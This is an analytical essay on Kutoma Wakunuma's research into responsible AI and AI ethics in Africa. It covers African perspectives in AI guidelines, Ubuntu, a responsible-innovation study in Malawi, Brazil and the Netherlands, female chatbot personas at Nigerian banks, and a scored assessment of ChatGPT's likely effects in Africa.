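# Kutoma Wakunuma on responsible AI and AI ethics in Africa

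## Who Wakunuma is and why she wants African perspectives in AI ethics

Kutoma Wakunuma is an associate professor in information systems at De Montfort University in Leicester, England. She studies the social and ethical effects of digital technology in Africa and Europe, and works in the university's Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility, where she has been interim co-director. According to The Conversation, a website that publishes articles by academics, her doctorate is in information and communication technologies for development and gender. She has worked on several EU-funded research projects, including ETICA, CONSIDER, SATORI, RRING and iRECS, with much of this work focused on emerging technologies, ethics and responsible innovation. She is also an ethics expert and project evaluator for the European Commission.

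Her writing on artificial intelligence (AI) in Africa centres on two open-access books. She edited the first, *Responsible AI in Africa* (2023), with Damian Okaibedi Eke, a philosopher who works on computer ethics, and Simisola Akintoye, a legal scholar. George Ogoh, who researches the ethics of emerging technology, joined them as an editor of the second, *Trustworthy AI* (2025). De Montfort University reported in *DMU researcher among most influential women in AI ethics* that the non-profit Women in AI Ethics had put Wakunuma on its 2025 list of a hundred women in the field. She was also running workshops with the Zambian parliament at the time. Most of her work is joint, so the arguments below belong to all the authors named with them.

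### The 2023 book

The book has nine chapters, including the introduction, and Wakunuma co-wrote three. She wrote the introduction with Eke and Akintoye, a chapter on the female personas of Nigerian banks' chatbots with Favour Borokini and Akintoye, and a chapter on the future of responsible AI in Africa with Eke and Schmidt Shilukobo Chintu. Other scholars wrote the remaining six, on subjects including Kenyan data scientists' views of robots as workmates and the AI policies of North African states. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, wrote the foreword.

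The editors use "responsible AI" to mean AI that is lawful, ethically defensible and acceptable in the society where people use it. Their argument rests mainly on the third condition. A system could comply with every law and still not be acceptable if the people it was meant for found it alien.

### The argument of the introduction

Eke and colleagues write that terms in AI ethics such as privacy, fairness, justice and trust mean different things to different people, and that their meaning and scope depend on the culture in which people discuss them. As an example, they cite Robinson's 2020 study of AI policy in the Nordic countries, where cultural values influenced how governments understood these terms.

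The editors then ask whose culture supplied the meanings now in use. They cite a review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), which found 11 principles recurring across 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. The editors say none of the 84 came from Africa or considered African contexts. They trace the principles to traditions in Western Europe, North America and East Asia, and conclude that others are shaping the debate without Africa in mind.

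Africa has moral traditions that bear on AI ethics. The editors therefore consider it epistemic injustice, which means unfairly discounting people as sources of knowledge, to leave these traditions out of a supposedly global discussion.

Most AI reaches Africa from the Global North (the richer, industrialised countries), where developers build it largely around their own values. Yet they expect people in the Global South (developing and emerging economies) to adopt it in much the same way. The editors predict that, in practice, this will alienate the intended users and produce "ineffective or misguided applications".

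### Checking the claim about the 84 guidelines

The review largely supports the editors' claim. Of the documents Jobin and colleagues list, 20 come from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, together more than a third. Another 19 come from European Union institutions and member states, and four from Japan. India and the United Arab Emirates have one each, so the Global South is not entirely absent, but the list includes no African government, company or university. The reviewers write that African countries are "not represented independently" of international organisations.

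That settles "in Africa", but "for Africa" is harder to check because Jobin and colleagues sorted the documents' audiences by type (companies, public bodies, developers), not by region. None of the titles they list mentions Africa or an African country.

African thought does appear in the 84 documents, though a mention in someone else's document counts for much less than authorship. Two of the documents are versions of a guide by the engineers' association IEEE. In a chapter of the earlier version, the IEEE Global Initiative's *Classical Ethics in A/IS*, a committee listed Ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition, among those it meant to draw on, and complained of a Western "monopoly on ethics". The later version, the IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design*, also mentions Ubuntu, alongside Aristotle, Kant and Confucius.

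The review was also dated by the time the editors relied on it. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher who wrote the second chapter of the 2023 book, chaired the group that drafted it. Six of the group's 24 members came from Africa, as Yilma (2025) notes in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, and they included a passage on human interconnectedness partly to reflect Ubuntu. So "without Africa in mind" was a fair description of the guidelines in 2019 but an overstatement by 2023. The underlying complaint persists, though. Yilma writes that none of the recent comprehensive surveys had identified an AI ethics initiative from African actors. In June 2026, African and European organisations began a four-year project to get African perspectives into global AI rules, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *Pan-African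 Research Consortium Launches 4-Year AI Governance Project to Centre African Values*.

### Absence and injustice

A count of documents by country can establish that African institutions had not issued guidelines. It cannot establish that anybody wronged them.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker, who coined the term epistemic injustice, distinguished two forms of it. In testimonial injustice, listeners give a speaker less credit because of who the speaker is. In hermeneutical injustice, structural barriers keep a group from accessing the shared concepts that people use to interpret the world, and so from contributing to them. Yilma, who describes both forms, thinks the complaint about Western AI ethics is chiefly about testimonial injustice. That would require cases in which people spoke and were given less credit because they were African. Eke and colleagues give no such case in their introduction.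 They also say that the reasons for the lack of African perspectives are not their focus, but those reasons are needed to distinguish injustice from mere absence.

Even without prejudice, one would expect few African guidelines, because guidelines tend to come from places that already have an AI industry and officials assigned to regulate it. Private companies issued 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies issued 18. The editors report that few African countries have AI policies that deal robustly with ethics, and that skills and money are short. They also cite a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC that by 2030 AI would bring economic gains of about $1.2 trillion to Africa, Oceania and the low-income Asian markets combined, compared with $7 trillion to China alone.

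In the foreword, Coeckelbergh suggests an explanation that the editors leave out: academics forget Africa probably because of Western biases and stereotypes. He recalls that he first learned about the continent through images of starving children. His explanation is plausible, and his experience is the right kind of evidence for testimonial injustice, but it is one person's recollection.

The charge of injustice looks stronger if it rests on structural barriers rather than prejudice. There can be injustice without a prejudiced listener if African scholars lack the funds to attend the meetings in which others decide what "fairness" means, and if that lack is partly a legacy of colonial rule. Jobin and colleagues warned in 2019 that the dominance of richer countries raised concerns about "neglecting local knowledge, cultural pluralism and global fairness", so anyone who kept drafting global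 principles in the same way after that had notice of the problem. This supports the editors' claim that the *continued* discussion without Africa amounts to injustice, and on this reading a head count cannot refute it.

### Where a principle comes from and whether it fits

Even if every current principle came from outside Africa, that would not make any of them wrong for Africa. The IEEE Global Initiative committee wrote that a dominant tradition may still have value for people outside it, in the same chapter in which it attacked the Western monopoly. Coeckelbergh goes further. He writes that ethics is "partly a universal matter", because human beings share similar needs and aspirations, and that a global ethics can appeal to universal human rights. He invites Africans to explore what they can do with Western frameworks and Westerners to learn from African ones, since Western ethics may be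 too individualistic.

Eke and colleagues only need to claim that a principle is incomplete until somebody says what it requires in a given place. They don't need the stronger claim that foreign principles are unsuitable, and their definition of responsible AI already includes compliance with human rights law. The 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues supports the weaker claim. It found wide agreement on the names of principles (transparency appears in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, privacy in 47) but much disagreement about what the principles meant, why they mattered and how to put them into practice.

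However, nearly all of those documents came from rich countries or international bodies, so differences between African and Western cultures can explain little of the disagreement. Some of it was between types of institution. For instance, data protection offices and non-profits favoured audits as a route to transparency, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes. Culture may well shape what people mean by privacy, but this evidence does not separate the effect of culture from the effect of employers' interests.

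A different figure in the review supports the editors' argument better, though they do not use it. Solidarity is the rarest of the 11 principles. It appears in six of the 84 documents, and most of those six discuss it in connection with jobs. If African traditions put community near the centre of ethics, as the editors later argued, then the guidelines neglect the value on which those traditions have most to offer.

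### Missing values and missing data

The prediction that AI built without African values will serve Africans badly is empirical, but the introduction cites no measured failure to support it. Some failures that look like evidence come instead from missing data, and people can find them without consulting a moral tradition. In his foreword to *Trustworthy AI*, Bernd Carsten Stahl, who directs a research group on responsible technology at the University of Nottingham, gives the example of a program that identifies disease but may not work for African patients because it was built on data from Europeans. Stahl calls this an "easy" problem because scientists can test for it and, with enough money, collect the missing data.

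Values come in later, in questions such as who may see the diagnosis or whether a clinic should spend scarce money on the program at all. To support the editors' prediction, a study would have to show a system failing at that stage, with users rejecting it or being harmed by it even though it worked as its designers intended. Wakunuma's field research, including a 2021 study in three countries, comes closer to providing such evidence than the introduction does.

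### One continent, many traditions

Africa has more than fifty states and an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 languages, according to Coeckelbergh. Eke and colleagues acknowledge that African societies are not monolithic, but write that African people share values rooted in similar ethical traditions, though communities describe those traditions differently.

This reply takes a reasonable form but has little content. In 2023 the editors do not list the shared values or say how to find out whether a given community holds them. Other contributors to their books are more cautious. Ruttkamp-Bloem calls it risky to speak of the continent as a homogeneous whole, though she does so for some general observations. Stahl says that what works in Cairo may not work in Lagos or Johannesburg, and that what succeeds among subsistence farmers may fail in a city. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, whom Yilma discusses,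 limits "African ethics" to moral beliefs found among many black peoples south of the Sahara, which leaves out about a dozen member states of the African Union.

Work on individual peoples suggests that African ethical traditions have both similarities and differences. *AI4people*, an article on the Ga of Ghana, puts Ubuntu at the centre of Ga ethics, far from the region where the word originated, which supports the editors' claim. But it also derives guidance on AI from Kpodziemɔ, a ritual the Ga perform when they first bring an infant outdoors, and holds that Ga ethics adds something to Ubuntu. The safest version of the editors' claim is probably that many African societies south of the Sahara give community more weight than most AI guidelines do. That is still enough to argue from, but it would not justify a single African code.

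### Ubuntu and a family's health records

Writers on African AI ethics cite Ubuntu more than any other tradition. Ubuntu is a family of southern African ethical ideas in which a person is a person through relations with others. On this view, people become full persons by living well with those around them, and they have a duty to seek harmony actively, not just to leave others alone.

If a hospital asks a woman for her genetic records to train a program that predicts inherited cancer, the usual rules leave the decision to her. She can sign a consent form or decline, and may later withdraw. Her sisters and daughters have no say, although the records also reveal something about their risks. Someone reasoning from Ubuntu would object that the hospital is treating the records as one person's property when they belong to a set of relationships. On this view, the hospital should talk to the family,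 ask how disclosure might affect its members, and explain how they and their community will share in any benefit. Some scholars would also hold such data in common. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes a proposal to treat data as a shared resource under cooperative care, with consent, privacy and ownership all understood in terms of relationships.

A problem arises when the woman and her family disagree. In their 2025 introduction, Eke and colleagues write that in Africa solidarity, shared responsibility and collective privacy "will take precedence over privacy of the individual". Taken literally, this would let her relatives overrule her refusal, though the editors do not say how they would decide such a case. The relatives might be right about the benefit to everyone, and she might have good reasons for keeping an illness from her in-laws. Much then depends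 on who speaks for the family. Mensah and van Wynsberghe, whose 2025 feminist critique the University of Cape Town summarises, warn that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can perpetuate existing marginalisation. One solution is to require the family's involvement *in addition to* the woman's consent, so that neither can release the records alone. This keeps much of Ubuntu's appeal, but it also gives her the individual veto that the editors' sentence seems to take away.

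Yilma makes a broader criticism, that Ubuntu is too unclear to guide anybody. A software developer who learns that a person is a person through others still does not know what to build. Yilma also argues that the tradition is not pan-African and may have weakened even in southern Africa. South Africa's interim constitution mentioned it, but the present one does not. Yilma read the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, and found values resembling Ubuntu only in Benin's, which does not use the word.

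The point about clarity is a good one, but it applies to other principles too. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines leave dignity undefined, seldom define responsibility and often fail to define privacy. Privacy became usable because legislators and courts spent decades working out what it requires in practice, and nobody has yet done the same for Ubuntu in AI. The survey of strategies is weaker evidence. Yilma chose the five strategies because they were the only ones from the 55 countries published in English, and what a ministry writes in a strategy may differ from what people in the country value. The drafters in Mauritius used Western policies as their benchmark, and Egypt's later charter on responsible AI is a national interpretation of existing international guidelines. Wakunuma and her co-editors could cite both as examples of the dependence they complain about.

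### What the 2025 introduction changes

By 2025 the editors had a more definite opponent. The European Union had passed its AI Act the year before, and an expert group appointed by the European Commission had earlier set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

- human control over the system
- safety and technical reliability
- protection of privacy and sound handling of data
- openness about how the system works
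- fair treatment of different groups of people
- benefit to society and the environment
- somebody who answers for the results

Eke and colleagues fear that African governments will copy the European rules without asking whether those rules suit their countries. They also distinguish responsible AI from trustworthy AI, terms that many writers use interchangeably. For them, responsible AI means setting out the principles and who is accountable for what, while trustworthy AI is the practical work of making systems that people in a particular place can rely on.

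They keep all seven European requirements and add usability in African contexts, accessibility and affordability, adaptability to local conditions, and decoloniality. They use decoloniality to mean that an AI system should be free of colonial patterns. To test for it, one asks which data went into the system, who decided how it was designed, and who controls the data and the algorithm now. Wakunuma is the lead author of the book's closing chapter on decoloniality.

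In 2023 the editors argued mainly that African voices were missing, and in 2025 they say what Africans would ask for. By accepting the European list as a base, they also concede in practice that a principle's foreign origin does not disqualify it. But some of the additions have little to do with moral tradition. A farmer in Bolivia or Nepal needs affordable AI that suits local conditions as much as one in Malawi does. These requirements arise from income and infrastructure, and would apply even if Africa had no distinctive ethics.

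The editors now support the claim to a distinctive African ethics by naming communal traditions (Ubuntu in South Africa, Ujamaa among Swahili speakers and Umunna among the Igbo of Nigeria) and tabulating nine African words for trust, with meanings such as dependence, hope, faith and confidence. The traditions partly fill the gap left in 2023. The word list helps less, because English speakers also use "trust" for reliance, faith and confidence, and the table has no European column, so it cannot show that Africans and Europeans understand trust differently.

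## What her field studies found in Malawi, Brazil, the Netherlands and Nigeria

Wakunuma has co-written two studies that provide some evidence from particular countries for the claim that foreign ideas about ethics fit African conditions poorly. One compares how people in Malawi, Brazil and the Netherlands try to make innovation serve society, and the other records how Nigerian banks present their chatbots.

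### Responsible innovation in Europe and elsewhere

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is a mainly European policy idea that researchers should anticipate the effects of their work and involve the people it affects. A common version consists of anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity (examining one's own aims and assumptions) and responsiveness (changing course based on what one learns). For instance, a company developing a pesticide would ask early on how it might affect bees and farm workers, bring beekeepers and workers into the discussion, and be prepared to change or drop the product.

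In *Reconceptualising responsible research and innovation from a Global South perspective* (2021), Wakunuma, de Castro and colleagues argued that RRI is based on the experience of the Global North. They said it suits north-western Europe, with its stable democracies, strong markets and technology industries, but is harder to apply even in southern and eastern Europe. They also argued that people in poorer countries already do much of what RRI asks, but scholars overlook them because they don't use the term. They called such work "RRI-like" and looked for a definition of RRI that would include it.

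### The choice of countries and the interviews

Wakunuma and her co-authors used maximum variation sampling, choosing cases that differ as much as possible. This suits early research because it shows the range of what exists. They took Malawi as a developing economy, Brazil as an emerging one and the Netherlands as a developed one, and compared them using figures from a UNESCO database.

| Indicator | Malawi | Brazil | Netherlands |
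|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (US dollars) | 300 | 8,650 | 45,638 |
| Research staff per million people | 258 | 2,368 | 11,207 |
| Patents granted per million people | 1.1 | 34.6 | 135.3 |
| Scientific publications per million people | 18 | 1,935 | 1,443 |
| Inequality (Gini index, higher is more unequal) | 54.0 | 51.3 | 29.3 |

Brazil falls between Malawi and the Netherlands on income, research staff and patents, but it publishes more per head than the Netherlands and is almost as unequal as Malawi.

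Such measures may understate African innovation. Gavi's *Africa’s innovations are overlooked because global measures don’t fit*, an article on the vaccine alliance's website, describes a review of 42 publications on the subject. It argues that patent and researcher counts assume the formal, high-tech innovation typical of rich countries, while informal firms and grassroots inventors dominate African economies. That supports the 2021 authors' complaint about overlooked work, but their own argument also gives reason to distrust the measures they partly relied on to compare countries.

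The evidence came from RRING, an EU-funded project on responsible innovation around the world. The authors reviewed policy documents and local projects, and drew on interviews with 16 people, including six from industry, five from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), four researchers and one government official. The country figures in the paper's text (eight in Brazil, four in the Netherlands and five in Malawi) add up to 17 rather than its stated total of 16, and the table suggests that Brazil should have seven.

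Interviewees did not need to know what RRI was. The interviewers asked them how they tackled large social problems and involved other people in their work. The six authors then compared their own interpretations, drawing on their earlier research in the three countries. All of them held posts at universities in Britain, the Netherlands or Spain.

Sixteen interviews can suggest categories, but they cannot show how common each category is. Five people cannot represent Malawi, and the authors do not claim that they do. They call the study exploratory and say the three countries do not represent the diversity of their groups. The country accounts quote no interviewees and rely mostly on published literature, so a reader cannot tell which findings came from the interviews.

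### From capital to livelihood

Wakunuma and colleagues concluded that responsible innovation lies on a continuum from capital-oriented to livelihood-oriented. They placed the Netherlands at the capital-oriented end, Malawi at the livelihood-oriented end and Brazil in between.

| | Capital-oriented | Livelihood-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Return on investment, new technology | Subsistence and local needs |
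| Who leads | Companies, universities, policymakers | Communities, NGOs, small enterprises |
| How people take part | Formal consultation | Informal co-operation |
| Knowledge used | Mainly scientific | Indigenous and other local knowledge has a larger role |
| Direction | Mostly top-down | More often bottom-up |

In the Netherlands, research funders write social and ethical requirements into their grants. One example is PEFerence, a consortium led by the chemical company Avantium to develop plastics from renewable materials. The EU helped fund it, and its members included potential users of the plastics, such as Lego. But few Dutch businesses had adopted RRI outside publicly funded projects.

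The main example from Malawi is BASEflow, a digital innovation company founded in 2017 to improve rural groundwater supplies. About a third of the country's water points are consistently out of order, and BASEflow is helping to map them all. It also trains the people responsible for water services, holds providers to agreed standards and pilots preventive maintenance. Because deforestation damages the land that feeds the groundwater, the company studies why people cut down trees and looks for other ways to raise household incomes. Households can also earn money by helping to supply clean water.

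Much of this matches RRI, though it isn't called that. Maintaining a pump before it breaks is a form of anticipation, and giving households a role in the supply is a form of inclusion. According to the paper, BASEflow illustrates practices common in Malawi, including community involvement and the sharing of indigenous knowledge.

BASEflow is an awkward example of informal, community-led innovation because it is a company that uses digital technology, works with the Malawian government and belongs to a programme funded by the Scottish Government. The paper does not describe any decision that villagers made or any occasion when they changed the company's plans. The case shows that innovation in Malawi can serve people's livelihoods, but not that the people who need the water are in charge.

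In Brazil the authors found both approaches. Formal programmes favoured technology for large industries, often with little public participation, while communities worked with NGOs and researchers on seed banks, microcredit and sustainable farming. The cosmetics company Natura combined the two by designing and testing farming systems with local growers, whom the authors describe as equal partners. Public universities also let researchers spend some of their working time on requests from local communities.

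### What the continuum leaves unclear

Wakunuma and colleagues chose a rich country, a poor one and one in between, so their results were likely to show a gradient from rich to poor. They cannot tell from these three cases whether the differences come from income, culture, colonial history or the strength of the state. They point to several of these causes, contrasting Dutch individualism with strong community ties in the South and attributing Malawi's pattern to scarce research funding, corruption and dependence on donors.

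If Malawians prefer informal arrangements, a government should be slow to replace them, but if they organise their own water supply because nobody else will, they may want the public funding and ethical oversight that the Dutch have. The authors acknowledge that good government support is "arguably beneficial", which fits the second explanation better.

The continuum also groups features that can occur separately. Amoamo and Ruckstuhl (2024), in *Conceptualizing RRI from a Global South perspective through Indigenous innovation practices*, share the 2021 paper's criticism of a "North-Centric" approach, but they study the high-tech science sector of New Zealand, a rich country where a national policy brings Māori knowledge into research. This case combines Indigenous knowledge, which the 2021 continuum places at the livelihood end, with high technology and national policy, which it places at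 the capital end. The rows of the table would probably work better as separate questions to ask about any project, wherever it takes place.

### From water points to AI

The 2021 study is not about AI, but in the 2023 book Eke and colleagues make much the same complaint about AI that the study made about RRI. In the book's foreword, Coeckelbergh proposes research close in method to the 2021 study. It would examine how people in Africa actually use digital technology, including cases where they may already be using it responsibly.

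The parallel is reasonable, but the earlier study provides no evidence about AI. Villagers can help decide where a pump goes and can see whether it works. They have much less influence over a language model that a foreign company has already trained. Community-led innovation may therefore be hardest to achieve in AI, where the editors want to extend it. The study's questions about who sets the aims and whose knowledge counts apply to AI more readily than its findings do.

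### The charge of treating the South as "other"

Some scholars object to this kind of comparison even when it is meant to include the South. Pandey (2024), in *Responsible innovation goes south*, argues that discussions of RRI have "othered" non-Western countries by treating Europe as the original and everyone else as a variant. Both insisting that all countries are the same and searching too hard for differences can have this effect.

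Pandey uses autoethnography, in which researchers analyse their own experience, and supports it with interviews and observation in India. At a conference in 2012, Pandey told a leading European scholar of RRI that India and Europe faced similar controversies over biotechnology. The scholar wanted to hear about "Indian" approaches instead, such as frugal innovation (making low-cost products for people with little money). Later, a book editor advised Pandey to write about frugal innovation because a Western scholar was already covering biotechnology in Europe.

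Pandey wanted to tell the story of a genetically modified aubergine. Before deciding whether to allow its sale, the Indian government held public consultations in seven states, which more than 8,000 people attended. In 2010 it imposed an indefinite moratorium. A government in the Global South had organised public deliberation about advanced technology, and that deliberation changed the outcome. A scholar who expected Southern innovation to be small, rural and informal could easily miss this example.

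Pandey does not discuss the 2021 study, but the criticism applies to part of it. Wakunuma and colleagues take the Dutch case as the model of RRI and then look for "RRI-like" activity elsewhere. Their summary table also assigns features to "Global North" and "Global South", although the Southern half of the sample covered only two countries. However, they warn that the South is not homogeneous, call the table's categories tentative and want the two regions to learn from each other. Unlike the people in Pandey's anecdotes, they also give Southern work equal standing.

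Pandey found that Indian officials and researchers used the European origin of RRI as a reason to put it off. A 2018 report on an Indian workshop ranked access, equity and inclusion above "the general ideas of ethics, engagement etc." A senior official said that responsibility was a step for the future. A ministry that wanted to avoid scrutiny could similarly cite the 2021 paper's remark that Malawi has concentrated on survival more than on the ethics of technology.

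Zhang (2025), in *Scandalous ‘firsts’ from the Global South?*, takes up Pandey's point about othering and adds evidence against assuming that people in the South put the community first. Studies in rural Ghana and Zimbabwe found individuals increasingly reluctant to let chiefs or heads of household decide for them whether to take part in research. These findings weaken the sharp contrast between an individualist North and a communal South, and are relevant to the family in the earlier example of genetic records.

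The 2021 study was small but worth doing, because the field has few case studies to support general claims about either hemisphere. According to a review that Zhang cites, only 6% of English-language articles on RRI from 2010 to 2019 engaged with case studies.

### Chatbots in Nigerian banks

Wakunuma's other study is directly about AI. In a chapter of the 2023 book, Borokini, Wakunuma and Akintoye examined the chatbots of Nigeria's commercial banks, which answer questions about accounts, sell mobile phone credit and take complaints. They started from the 22 commercial banks listed by the Central Bank of Nigeria, then searched bank websites, social media and news reports. They did not interview customers or designers.

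They judged each chatbot's gender by three cues:

- its name
- its avatar, the picture that represents it, including hair and clothing
- other descriptions, such as pronouns, adjectives and behaviour people associate with one gender

By December 2021, ten of the 22 banks had introduced a chatbot, and two of those chatbots had been discontinued. The authors classified seven of the ten as female, one as male and two as gender-neutral.

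The count of seven female chatbots includes Ecobank's Rafiki. The chapter's table labels Rafiki gender-neutral, but its analysis of avatars places Rafiki among those with women's hairstyles, make-up and clothes. Without Rafiki, the count is six. The chapter also mistakenly lists United Bank for Africa, whose Leo is the only male chatbot, among the banks with female chatbots, and omits Stanbic IBTC, whose Sami is female. On either count, most of the chatbots were female, including at least six of the eight still in use.

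The chatbots' pictures made them seem female more often than their names did. The authors classed only three of the ten names as female and six as neutral, but seven of the avatars looked like women. Some of the banks' descriptions also gave the chatbots personalities. First City Monument Bank introduced Temi as "your personal person", who would always have time for the customer, and Sterling Bank promised that Kiki would never ignore a message.

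The inventory is good evidence of how banks presented their chatbots at that date, and because it covers the whole list of commercial banks, sampling error is not a concern. It is weaker evidence of why banks presented them that way. Borokini and colleagues see a "direct relationship" between female chatbots, social stereotypes, the many women in service jobs and the shortage of women in technology (women make up 18% of Nigerian developers), but they do not report who designed these ten chatbots. They also cite a study of 1,375 chatbots that found female designs predominant, especially in customer service, so the causes of the Nigerian pattern may not be specific to Nigeria.

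### Effects on users

The paper's main concern is that an endlessly patient female assistant teaches customers to expect the same patience from women. An inventory cannot test this because it contains no observations of users.

Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) tested part of this chain in *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*. They played AI-generated English voices from a popular commercial platform to a diverse group of listeners, who chose adjectives and wrote comments to describe them. The voices read either sexualised scripts or neutral text. Listeners more often described the female-sounding voices in sexualised and submissive terms, and associated the male-sounding ones with dominance and positive traits. People therefore do hear gender stereotypes in synthetic voices. However, a sexualised voice is very different from a bank's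 cartoon assistant, and the experiment measured what people thought of the voices, not how they later treated women.

Such experiments also depend on closely matched voices. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026), 195 people heard female voices and 193 heard male ones. Listeners distinguished the introverted version from the extroverted one only when the voice was female. People might listen for personality more closely in women, but the introverted male voice had a noticeable southern US accent, which could have blurred the difference.

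A bank could test the Nigerian authors' worry by giving customers the same chatbot with a randomly assigned female, male or neutral appearance. Researchers would then compare how politely customers wrote to it and, some weeks later, how they treated the bank's female staff.

### Recommendations to designers and policymakers

Borokini and colleagues want development teams to ask at the start whether a chatbot needs a gender, stop making chatbots female by default, and follow guidelines for gender-equal design. They also recommend more diverse teams and regular discussion between developers, researchers and users. These steps take little effort, so weak evidence of harm may be enough to justify them.

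They also suggest using chatbots to counter stereotypes, for example by presenting female chatbots in roles where women are rare. They cite Leo as a successful male chatbot in a field dominated by women. Earlier in the chapter, however, they warn that Leo could reinforce the belief that men are more capable, because the press had called it Nigeria's smartest banking chatbot. The same design could therefore weaken or strengthen a stereotype, and only research with users could establish which.

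Letting customers choose an assistant's gender does not remove the problem. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a team that gave its assistant a male voice and then considered adding a female one. If the two differed only in voice, users would be choosing on gender alone, but making the female version warmer or more deferential would build the stereotype into its personality.

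For government, the chapter recommends gender-inclusive technology policies that regulators carry out, since equality goals are often lost when policies are implemented. It also recommends that banks include women across their departments and recommit to Nigeria's 2012 principles for sustainable banking. The authors question whether the banks should be spending money on chatbots at all. Unemployment had reached 33.3% by the end of 2020, and bank employment had fallen from 103,610 to 95,026 in a year. Customers were complaining about poor service, and the authors suggest that hiring and training more staff might have been a better answer.

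## Her assessment of generative AI in Africa and the question of data colonialism

Unlike the Nigerian banks' chatbots, which answered a narrow range of questions about accounts, ChatGPT can discuss almost anything. The American company OpenAI launched it in November 2022. ChatGPT is an example of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code from patterns in its training data. In *Africa, ChatGPT, and Generative AI Systems*, Wakunuma and Eke (2024) assessed the good and harm that such systems might do in Africa. They reinterpreted scores from an earlier paper and did no fieldwork.

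### How the scoring works

The scores come from *The ethics of ChatGPT* (Stahl and Eke, 2023), so Eke is an author of both papers. Stahl and Eke combined the checklists of three established methods for anticipating the ethical problems of new technology with a list of AI issues published by the European Parliament. This gave them 93 partly overlapping issues, from informed consent to animal welfare.

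For each issue, they wrote a short account of how ChatGPT might make things better or worse. They rated both the benefit and the harm from 1 (low) to 3 (high) for likelihood and for severity, meaning the size of the effect. Multiplying the two ratings gives a score. For example, a moderately likely (2) and large (3) benefit would score 6, while an unlikely (1) and moderate (2) harm from the same issue would score 2.

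Wakunuma and Eke kept the issues with "a total score of 3 and above", but did not explain how they worked out the total. If they had added likelihood and severity, eight of the nine possible pairs would pass, because only 1 + 1 falls short. Stahl and Eke multiplied them, which gives these results:

| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Likelihood 2** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
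| **Likelihood 3** | 3 | 6 | 9 |

A threshold of 3 is low, since six of the nine pairs reach it and the average of the nine results is 4. A benefit that the raters thought unlikely would pass if it were large enough, yet Wakunuma and Eke say the likelihood scores show that the selected issues need "maximum attention".

Stahl and Eke also calculated a "total impact" by subtracting harm from benefit. Wakunuma and Eke cannot have used that figure to choose their issues, because they kept bias and intergenerational justice, and Stahl and Eke had found more harm than benefit in both. Wakunuma and Eke probably used the benefit score alone. They write that Africa should concentrate on issues with high positive scores, and their table contains 10 of the 11 issues to which Stahl and Eke gave the maximum benefit score.

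The table lists 40 issues but omits digital divides, social inclusion and "North–south justice", all of which were on the original list and seem especially relevant to Africa. Selecting issues by ChatGPT's likely benefits would explain this, because it would exclude any issue where ChatGPT is likely to do little good, however much harm it might do. Wakunuma and Eke discuss the digital divide elsewhere in the paper, but not among their findings.

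### Applying general scores to Africa

The scores describe ChatGPT in general, and Stahl and Eke based some of them on how earlier technologies had developed in "western society". They also assumed that ChatGPT would be free to everyone. But Eke and colleagues reported in the 2023 book that about 40% of Africans had no electricity and that 82% of learners in sub-Saharan Africa had no internet access. The paid version of ChatGPT cost $20 a month in 2023, or $240 a year, which is 80% of the figure for Malawi's GDP per person in Wakunuma's 2021 study. A tutoring benefit that is likely in Leicester may therefore be unlikely in rural Malawi, and its score should be lower there.

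Wakunuma and Eke adapted the discussion to African conditions but kept the scores unchanged. Stahl himself later gave a reason against this when he argued, in *Locating the Ethics of ChatGPT* (2025), that the technology's ethical issues arise from its relationship with users, which depends on the wider social and technical system.

They acknowledge that the study covers only the views of academic researchers, and they recommend further work on particular countries and industries. They did not ask African farmers, teachers or patients what they wanted from ChatGPT. An inexpensive improvement would be to have groups in Lusaka and Lagos score the 93 issues again. Stahl and Eke expected other people to reach different results and said they would welcome those results.

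In their abstract, Wakunuma and Eke call the concerns about bias, intergenerational justice, labour and cultural diversity "unique". They are more cautious in the main text, where they present the benefits as shared by Africans and other people. The concerns come from a general checklist, so they are not unique either. Poverty, unreliable electricity and the shortage of digital text in African languages may make these concerns more serious in Africa, but the scores do not measure that.

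### The findings

The authors pair benefits with harms throughout. On the subjects most relevant to Wakunuma's wider argument, they found the following:

| Subject | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | More African data could correct some of the bias against Africa | Models reproduce racism and sexism from the internet |
| Languages | Translation, dictionaries and learning apps could help preserve African languages | Models trained on unrepresentative data may serve speakers badly |
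| Labour | New jobs, help with difficult tasks, easier ways to start a business | Lost jobs, pressure to retrain, exploitation of the workers who help build AI |
| Environment | Less waste and energy use in other industries | High carbon emissions from training and running models |
| Culture | New art and stories, more attention to marginalised groups | Stereotypes, and appropriation by people who don't understand a culture |

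These possibilities are reasonable, but the authors do not estimate their size, so a reader cannot tell whether the benefit or the harm is larger. Some of the benefits are also doubtful. For example, the authors count compressing a model to use less energy as a benefit, but this only reduces AI's harm to the environment.

Their remedy for bias is more and better African data. They write that as data become "larger and more diverse", the outputs will be more representative. But data can grow without becoming more diverse. If African sources made up 1% of a small collection of text and 1% of one ten times larger, a model trained on the larger collection would have more African material to learn from, but 99% of the text would still come from other regions.

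The authors suggest uses in eight areas, including education, healthcare, tourism and public services. For example, ChatGPT could advise farmers on weather, pests and market prices, though they cite no trial in which farmers followed its advice. Stahl and Eke had warned that ChatGPT sometimes produces fluent but false statements, and a farmer given the wrong pesticide dose could lose a season's crop.

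### African languages and the limits of the models

Wakunuma and Eke wrote in 2024 that what systems like ChatGPT can do is "very limited". This is out of date, because the strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, the latest OpenAI model they mention. Greater capability makes some of the benefits they list more likely, but also harms such as job losses, so the 2023 scores need revising in both directions.

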